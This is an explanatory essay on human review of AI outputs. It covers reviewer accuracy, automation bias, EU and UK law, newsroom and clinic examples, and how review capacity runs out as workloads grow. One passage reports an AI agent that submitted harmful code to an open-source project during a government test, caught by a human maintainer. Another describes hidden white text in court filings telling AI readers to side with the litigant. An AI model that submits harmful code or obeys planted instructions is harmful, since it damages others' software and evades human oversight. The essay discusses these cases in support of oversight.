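# Human oversight of AI outputs: how well reviewers perform, and when people should step in

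## What output review is, and where else a person can step in

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Many laws, professions and companies depend on it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Often the person checks the finished work, as when a doctor reads an AI-drafted letter before it goes to the patient, or a programmer reads an AI-written change before it enters the code. This is called output review, and people disagree about how much protection it gives now that AI systems write fluent text whether or not they have the facts right. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since the same person might do more good by stepping in earlier, while the system is still planning or doing the work.

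Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. They consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. The least demanding standard is handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection, the main aim of output review, is more demanding because a wrong output may look like any other. The most demanding standard, which they call synergy, is met when the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves correct ones alone, and the two together do better than either would separately.

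### One reply, from brief to audit

Suppose a patient on a blood thinner messages her doctor through the clinic's website to ask what she can take for a sore knee. An AI system drafts a reply recommending ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in someone on that drug. Real clinics have tested this arrangement. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, with the live pilots mainly inside the inbox of Epic, an electronic health record system. Clinicians in the pilots seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use.

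A person can first step in at the brief, which consists of the instructions the system works from and the records it may read. There is no answer to review yet, but the person can still decide everything about it, including whether an AI system should answer questions about medication at all. An instruction to compare every drug the system recommends with the patient's medication list could prevent the ibuprofen error in this message and in later ones like it. In a hospital, though, other staff have probably written a standing brief for all messages, and the doctor who signs the reply may never have read it.

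Some systems next set out a plan: look up the last visit, answer the question about the knee, offer an appointment. The doctor can see what the system is about to do and add a missing step by writing one sentence. But the doctor can't tell from the plan whether the steps will go well. For example, "Check the medication list" doesn't show whether the list is complete or two years old.

A person can also step in between the steps of a model's work. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* describes a model that builds replies through a sequence of defined tasks, each with its own prompt. Work of this kind can leave intermediate results that a person can inspect. One might be a list of the patient's current drugs. If a blood thinner is missing because another hospital prescribed it, the doctor can add it, and every later step will use the corrected list. The omission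 is much harder to spot in the finished draft, because the draft never mentions the drug.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little direction. It may do more than write; for example, it might book a blood test or renew a prescription. A checkpoint is a fixed point in the work where the system must wait for a person's approval. The doctor sees the proposed action and can allow, change or refuse it, but this doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. If a system only writes text, the only action to approve is sending it, so approval and output review are the same.

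At output review, the doctor sees the whole reply before it reaches the patient and can correct a sentence, discard the draft or write a new one. But the draft shows only the results of the system's earlier choices. To find out which records the system read or what it left out, the doctor has to open the chart and redo part of the work.

After the reply is sent, an auditor can read it alongside thousands of others, knowing what happened next, and find patterns that no single doctor could notice. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It improves the system for later patients, but the current patient has already read the advice. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that after-the-fact oversight is limited by whether anyone can still undo the action. For example, banks can reverse the payment in some frauds they catch late, but nobody can reverse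 a patient's bleed.

In output review, a person checks a finished AI output before anyone uses it and can accept, correct or reject it. In early intervention, a person sets, checks or changes something before the output is finished, such as the brief, the plan, a decision or a step. An audit does not count as either. Both kinds of involvement can cover every case or only a sample, and the law may require them always or only when an affected person asks, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

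Nominal review is sign-off without real scrutiny. A doctor who sends forty drafts in ten minutes leaves the same record of approvals as one who checked each draft against the chart. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), contrasts meaningful oversight, which improves the decisions, with a "symbolic gesture". The reviewer is not always at fault. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose builders include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement and never design the system to act on that person's judgment.

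### What a reviewer needs

In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for AI text systems, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that the literature tends to invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they see or whether they may overrule the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an effective overseer has the causal power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A tired doctor may lack self-control in their sense, and one whose real aim is to clear the inbox may lack fitting intentions. For someone reviewing drafts, power and knowledge translate into four practical requirements.

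Reviewers need expertise. Manheim and Homewood distinguish a reviewer who slips from one who does not understand the kind of failure in question. Another review can help with a slip, but it won't catch the ibuprofen error if neither reviewer knows about the interaction.

The time spent on review is harder to measure. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who built on a draft took a median of 53 seconds from reading to acting, against 34 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. They then spent less time writing (74 seconds against 88), so the total was about the same, at roughly two and a half minutes. The extra 19 seconds is enough to read a short draft but hardly enough to look anything up, though some checking may happen during editing. These seconds add up over a day's messages, so review capacity matters. Review capacity is the reviewer time available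 per period at the depth of checking required.

A reviewer also needs authority and the ability to use it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to set grades in 2020. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Even an operator with formal power may hesitate to override a recommendation for fear that it will later prove right.

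Finally, the reviewer needs a way to check the output that does not depend on the AI. If a doctor checks the draft against an AI-written summary of the chart, both may contain the same error. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, asked how operators could tell that the computer had gone wrong if it also generated their displays. She relayed a suggestion that the main readings be wired directly to the operator. A doctor can similarly check the original record, consult a drug reference or call the patient.

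### Measuring a reviewer

Two numbers describe how well someone reviews. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, since someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. The two measures come from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to human oversight.

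If 40 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches half of the errors stops 20 and lets 20 through. If the reviewer also flags 5% of the 960 sound drafts, that adds 48 false alarms, so 20 of the 68 flags, or 29%, are right. If *e* is the share of drafts with errors, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*). When errors are scarce enough, the second term in the denominator is larger than the first, and even a careful reviewer is wrong about most of the drafts they flag.

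Now suppose the AI system improves so that only 20 drafts contain an error, and the reviewer's detection rate falls to 25% because errors have become rare.

| Per 1,000 drafts | 40 errors, half caught | 20 errors, a quarter caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20 | 5 |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 15 |
| Sound drafts flagged (5%) | 48 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 9% |
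| Drafts read per error caught | 50 | 200 |

The system makes half as many errors, but the number that reach patients falls by only a quarter. Nearly all of the protection patients have now comes from the system's own accuracy. Without a reviewer, 20 errors would get through, the same number that got through with a reviewer before the system improved.

These figures are invented, and a fall from 50% to 25% is probably too steep for a halving of the errors, but there is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold, and the same effect occurs in trained radiologists and security officers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports it in people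 who label data, but also finds that false alarms fall as targets get rarer. (If the false-alarm rate in the right-hand column dropped to 2%, about one flag in five would be right instead of one in eleven.) In one of that paper's experiments, people missed more than half of the targets when targets appeared in 10% of cases, and pooling more people's judgments did not lower the miss rate, because adding reviewers doesn't help when most of them miss the same thing.

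However, Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many such misses disappear when people can correct their last response, which suggests that searchers had got into the habit of answering "nothing here" too quickly. All of this work concerns looking for or labelling targets, which is a different task from reading a paragraph for a false statement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) nonetheless extends the rarity effect to AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of planted AI errors with a 10% false alarm rate, which suggests that the starting figures above are plausible.

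### Why reviewers accept what they should question

Bainbridge had already argued that automation leaves people with monitoring, which they do badly. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for rare faults. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She thought it a more serious irony that the operator must check that the automatic system is doing its job well, when it was installed because it does that job better than the operator. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear by what standard a human should accept or refuse it. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" and added that the operator's skills fade with disuse.

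Some of this doesn't apply to the doctor, who has to respond to every draft and still sees patients, but the point about standards does. The better a system becomes at medicine, the harder it is to tell from a disagreement between doctor and draft which of them is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the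 instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. The students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so overconfidence in it does not explain these errors. Despite these errors, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, an average of 88.67 against 83.68.

Skitka calls the two kinds of failure omission and commission errors. The doctor makes an omission error if the draft doesn't mention the patient's blood thinner and the doctor doesn't think of it. Sending the draft recommending ibuprofen even though the chart open on the screen lists the blood thinner would be a commission error.

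Anchoring is the pull of the first answer people see on their later judgment, and it can affect reviewers who don't trust the machine. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate. The median was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Similarly, a doctor who would have asked to see the knee within three days may read "two weeks" in the draft, change it to one week, and believe the draft is now correct.

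Finally, fluency affects whether a claim seems true. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out well and others in colours that were harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and colour contrast is very different from polished writing. Extending the finding to prose relies on the researchers' explanation that ease of processing in general makes a statement seem truer. When a human colleague writes a letter, a confident and orderly style may be some evidence of knowledge. For the large language models that write these drafts, Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that style is not a reliable sign of whether a statement has support. A sentence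 that wrongly recommends ibuprofen can read as well as the correct one.

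## The case for checking the finished output

People who favour output review would check the finished output because only that reaches the patient. The patient with the sore knee never sees the system's plan, its prompts or the list of drugs it retrieved. She sees the reply, and she may act on it within the hour. If the system misreads a record halfway through but the mistake drops out before the final draft, nobody needs to catch it. And a sensible plan won't protect her if the last step goes wrong.

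### One check, whatever went wrong

The ibuprofen could have got into the draft in several ways. The hospital's standing instructions might not mention drug interactions, the medication list might be two years old, or the model might have written something false despite good instructions and a complete list. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. A doctor who knows what the patient takes can catch the ibuprofen in every case, without working out how it got there.

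Checking the finished output matters most for failures that nobody foresaw. In July 2026, an AI agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The test allowed open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a human maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it. Earlier safeguards had failed: AISI had not instructed the agent against misusing its internet access, and it had no purpose-built monitoring of the test as it ran. The maintainer was able to reject the code without having any control over the agent.

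SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a student in Texas had warned the maintainer about the contribution. This was also a single catch, so it doesn't establish a detection rate. AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

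Checking the finished output can also catch interference that a reader of the inputs would miss. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a Connecticut litigant who hid white text on a white background in court filings, telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. The court was not using AI to decide the filing, so the hidden text had no effect. If a clerk had asked an AI system for a summary, nothing would have looked odd to someone reading the filing on screen, but a reviewer comparing the summary with the filing might have wondered why the summary favored the litigant.

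All of this depends on sending out the same text that was approved. Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector and has a background in operational risk, also describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft and removed them. The court still received the uncorrected draft. Hopkins would tie every approval to a specific version, so that nobody can quietly replace what the reviewer checked.

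### Someone who answers for it

Output review also settles who has to explain a mistake. A model developer, a software supplier, a hospital's IT department and a doctor may all have contributed to one bad reply, and each can blame the others. If the doctor must approve the reply, the patient knows whom to ask. The professions had such arrangements long before AI. In *Human-in-the-loop*, the law firm Macfarlanes compares AI to a junior team member whose drafts an experienced lawyer has to review, and calls human review a natural extension of that supervision.

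English courts also require lawyers to check AI research. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases of actual or suspected use of AI material that lawyers had not checked. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before relying on it. These sources include the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments, which let a reviewer check the research without relying on the AI. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work.

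A court can penalise the lawyer with a costs order or a referral to the regulator. If the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, the court can also start proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges added that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Responsibility extends beyond the lawyer who signs, because the judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure that their lawyers comply.

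The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Its 2026 paper, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposes no further AI rules for statements of case, the documents in which parties set out their claims and defences, provided that each names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. But for trial witness statements, the Council would have lawyers declare that AI did not generate the content, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*. The difference makes sense because a lawyer can check a legal argument against the law but cannot check a witness's memory, and a witness who first reads a fluent AI version may come to accept its wording.

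The GMC, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI in its guidance *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. Developers, employers and others who create, test or update the technology remain responsible for those parts of the work. The doctor is therefore responsible for sending the ibuprofen advice, and whoever maintains the system is responsible for how they tested it. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* also holds doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions.

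Regulators have had few occasions to apply these rules. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports six complaints to the GMC about five doctors' use of AI in the first half of 2026, and two from 2025 that reached the investigation stage. It is too early to tell whether the duty makes doctors check more carefully. It gives them a reason to, but no extra time, and lack of time is the first objection critics raise to output review.

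### What the law requires of an overseer

In the EU, the main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must put the overseers in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

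- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

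The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 covers both the power to disregard or override an output, which is the simplest form of output review, and a stop button, which lets the overseer act before the output exists. It therefore supports checking finished outputs without making that check the only safeguard. It also sets no detection rate. Being able to remain aware of automation bias is a modest standard, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment knew their aid was fallible and still followed its wrong advice.

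These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has given people specific safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. People can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so whether they apply to an organisation that claims to have a real reviewer depends on what counts as meaningful.

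The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the result. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, and it must cover every decision about a person, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. Merely entering the data does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before any decision about a particular person.

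The ICO's standard is close to a legal definition of output review, and it does not count some of the earliest forms of intervention. A hospital could write an excellent brief for its system and still be making solely automated decisions under that standard.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, applies the test to employers. Most employers the ICO dealt with believed that their hiring tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the decisions were solely automated. In one case study, a manager has access to every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score for each. The manager looks closely at the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them, so people who applied for the same job can get very different treatment. The ICO considers these quick rejections rubber-stamping.

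The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code is due to follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

Even a meaningful review may not be enough for a public official. Legal responsibility stays with the public authority. Huq argues that the authority's common-law duty to inquire should extend to an AI system's suitability and reliability when the system materially influences a decision. That duty comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which a minister overruled a local council's school plans without finding out whether the council could carry them out. The duty is not heavy, because courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. But if Huq is right, an official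 can't meet it by reading each recommendation carefully while knowing nothing about how often the system is wrong.

### When checking is easier than doing

Another argument is that checking an answer can take much less effort than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a machine or a lucky guess. If AI work is like this, people can avoid most of the effort by handing over the task and checking the result.

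Formal proofs come closest to this ideal. The author writes every step in a language a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic. A proof that passes is as reliable as the checker and its axioms, however long or strange it is. A person still has to read the statement being proved, because a machine can correctly prove something other than what was wanted. Software tests are weaker but take little effort. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones, so they find errors only in the cases somebody thought to include.

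A hospital could automate the check for the ibuprofen with a program that compares every drug named in a draft with the patient's medication list and a table of interactions. The check would be only as reliable as the list and the table. But such a program can't determine whether this knee needs an examination this week, or whether the patient will understand the warning. To judge those points, the doctor has to think about the case much as if there were no draft. The argument that checking takes less effort than doing the work no longer applies, because the check has become a second attempt at the work.

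A single document can need both simple checks and human judgment. Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in the Norwegian town of Røros, has used AI on hundreds of items since January 2026. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"), its editor-in-chief, Vold (2026), and a colleague report that the model repeatedly put quotations into a summary of meeting minutes that contained none. Anyone can check a quotation by searching the minutes for it, and having the model check its own quotations in an extra step reduced the problem. Deciding whether the summary left out something important takes judgment. Fjell-Ljom has a person make the final decision wherever a task needs journalistic judgment or an error would have serious consequences, and it prefers fixed rules to generative AI where rules are enough.

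An independent source makes checking easier, but someone has to produce it. In another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. Comparing the two may have been quick once the second transcript existed.

Supporters of output review can accept that some uses of AI don't need a person checking every output. Writing for the IAPP, privacy executive Orrie Dinstein and technology executive Jaymin Kim favor human review when AI makes consequential decisions, such as approving a reimbursement, and periodic oversight for a chatbot that helps customers find a form. A person who adjusts every routine output can introduce errors as well as correct them.

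### What a check costs in three Norwegian newsrooms

Estimates of how much effort checking takes in daily work are rare. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, the information scientist Trattner (2026) reports asking three Norwegian news organisations for theirs, but none had measured it. Trattner has an interest in all three, since two help fund his research centre and he is preparing a grant application with the third, Fjell-Ljom.

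At VG, the largest of the newsrooms, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Across all the newsrooms that use the system, it rejected about one in six in October 2026. A journalist then checks the rest and, in some newsrooms, an editor does too. The automatic check costs little and spares journalists some of the bad suggestions, but the people responsible for the article still decide.

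The time estimates come from Bergens Tidende, a regional daily whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own each day. The reporters are not currently allowed to use AI to write these stories, but an AI system writes a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor looks at it. The paper's development editor estimated the times per story, and multiplying them by 20 gives the total for a busy day.

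| Task | Per story | 20 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes | 60 to 100 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI version | A few seconds to 2 minutes | At most 40 minutes |
| Editor checks it | 1 to 2 minutes | 20 to 40 minutes |

The reporters save time even if every check is slow. If the editors' time is included, the slowest checks total 80 minutes, which is longer than the fastest writing would take, although an editor would presumably also check a version written by a reporter. About one short version in ten needs correcting, so a busy day adds roughly two corrections.

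Trattner's explanation is that the reporter has just written the story, and so already knows who said what and which point matters most, and can check the summary without looking anything up. In many offices, the person checking first has to find out what a right answer would look like. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. In another survey, of 1,150 US employees, respondents spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates and concern longer documents, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing the material.

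The task also helps, because the summaries are short and everything in them should come from one finished text. The development editor told Trattner that hallucinations (invented content) almost never occur in them. A colleague at Schibsted Media, the group that owns both VG and Bergens Tidende, called hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI content generally. Trattner thinks both may be right, since a narrow task may produce fewer errors and a reporter who knows the story may spot them faster, but he can't separate the two effects. The editor's estimate also includes only errors that somebody noticed. To measure what share of errors reporters catch, the newspaper would have to plant errors in some summaries and count how many got through.

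Like the reporter, a doctor who examined the knee yesterday may need only seconds to see that the draft is wrong, but a doctor covering a colleague's inbox has to read the chart first.

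## The case that checking the finished output is often a formality

That doctor could also send the draft without opening the chart. Critics of output review think this kind of review in name only is common. They mostly blame institutions that assign reviews without finding out whether anyone can do them.

### Rules that take the reviewer for granted

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials may overrule the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The texts rarely cite evidence that people can perform the required oversight.

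Green then compares each demand with the research. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to escape because any human involvement satisfies its wording. Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the machine is wrong, and most of the studies Green cites find that people follow bad advice and override good advice. Police officers in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they actually were. American judges do override scores that estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again, but often to detain people the tool would release. None of the texts defined meaningful involvement, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. The UK data protection regulator has since drafted a fairly detailed definition, which addresses the vagueness, but nobody has shown that reviewers who meet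 it catch more errors.

Green argues that if people can't do the checking, a rule requiring it does harm, because it lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases the court's worries about accuracy and due process return.

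The rule also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the person who checks its output. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's empirical evidence comes from scores, forecasts and face matches, so it isn't direct evidence of how people handle fluent text. The evidence is also mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of their risk tool's errors. Green also argues that good quality control makes it easier to adopt a system that is unjust however accurate it is. That argument would hold even if reviewers were perfect, but it will persuade only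 people who already object to the system.

Green proposes replacing the rule with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be prohibited. For the others, the agency would assess how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide largely on its own. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could help only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve new surveillance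 technology.

An agency could still use human review under this scheme, but it would first have to show that the review works. A public hospital might have to plant errors in AI drafts and count how many its doctors caught before it could rely on their signatures. The scheme requires this evidence for people working with AI, but not for people who continue to work alone. If unaided officials make many mistakes, that default also causes harm.

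### The nearest person takes the blame

The Detroit detective was what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

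Elish compares who had control in accidents with who got the blame. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off backup cooling pumps and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

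In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they fly. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish argues that part of the trouble lies in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong.

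A handful of accidents can't show how common this is, and Elish includes a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. By comparison, a doctor who signs a bad draft is easy to blame, because the error was on the screen.

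Elish asks regulators to rethink how they assign responsibility, and suggests that certification should cover how people and machines work together as well as the machine, but doesn't propose a rule to replace human oversight. This challenges one of the main arguments for output review, that somebody clearly answers for the result. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have prevented the error. English judges partly addressed this when they extended lawyers' duties to the people who run their firms.

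Blame can also make the review worse. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on an experiment in which mock jurors considered malpractice suits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When an AI system had flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. So a radiologist who misses something is safer in court if the AI missed it too. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they saw figures on how often the AI errs.

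In both cases the AI was right. Radiologists can be sued for wrongly overriding the AI, but they get no credit in court for correctly dismissing a false alarm, because doing so usually harms nobody and never leads to a trial. The cautious course is to go along with every flag and order another scan. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries about this kind of defensive medicine. A doctor who practises it may have read the scan carefully and privately thought the AI was wrong.

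Real lawsuits involving AI are rarer than mock ones. Richard Anderson, who runs the large American malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, has seen almost none, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He warns that a doctor who follows the AI away from the accepted standard of care is also exposed to lawsuits. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), Anderson says that the law on suing doctors and hospitals is established, but there is almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients. Such a shield would give doctors less reason to defer to the AI, but it might also make them less inclined to check it.

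### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Even a willing reviewer with nothing to fear needs enough hours. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito of the UTIE Research Institute in Japan builds a model on this point. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* the review capacity. Real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

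Suppose a patent office receives 300 applications a week and each needs two hours, for a total of 600 hours. If the examiners have only 500, either 50 applications go unread or the average application gets 100 minutes instead of 120. Naito cites a study of something similar, in which promotions cut the hours patent examiners got for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

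An overloaded institution may not notice that its reviewers are missing more errors. If a share *p* of *V* outputs contains errors and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, they catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 40 errors, reviewers catch 20 and miss 20. If the volume doubles and the rush cuts the detection rate to 20%, they catch 16 and miss 64. Managers who count only the errors that reviewers report will see a drop from 20 to 16, which looks like a slight improvement.

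The model's main result is that review work eventually outgrows reviewer capacity if an institution hires only a few people a year. The work tends to grow by a percentage, since each year's increase builds on the last, while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, its annual increase eventually exceeds any fixed addition, and spare capacity then shrinks until none is left. The table follows an imaginary office that starts with 500 hours of review work and 1,000 hours of reviewer time a week.

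| Year | Hours of work, growing 30% a year | Fixed capacity | Capacity growing by 100 hours a year | Doubled capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 650 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 845 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,099 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1,428 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,856 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 2,413 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

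With fixed capacity, the office falls behind during the third year. Steady hiring delays this until just before the end of the fourth year, and doubling the staff at the start delays it until the sixth.

The exact delay from doubling is easy to derive. If the load starts at *W*, after *t* years it is *W* × 1.3ᵗ. It reaches a fixed capacity *C* when *W* × 1.3ᵗ = *C*, and taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*W*) / ln 1.3.

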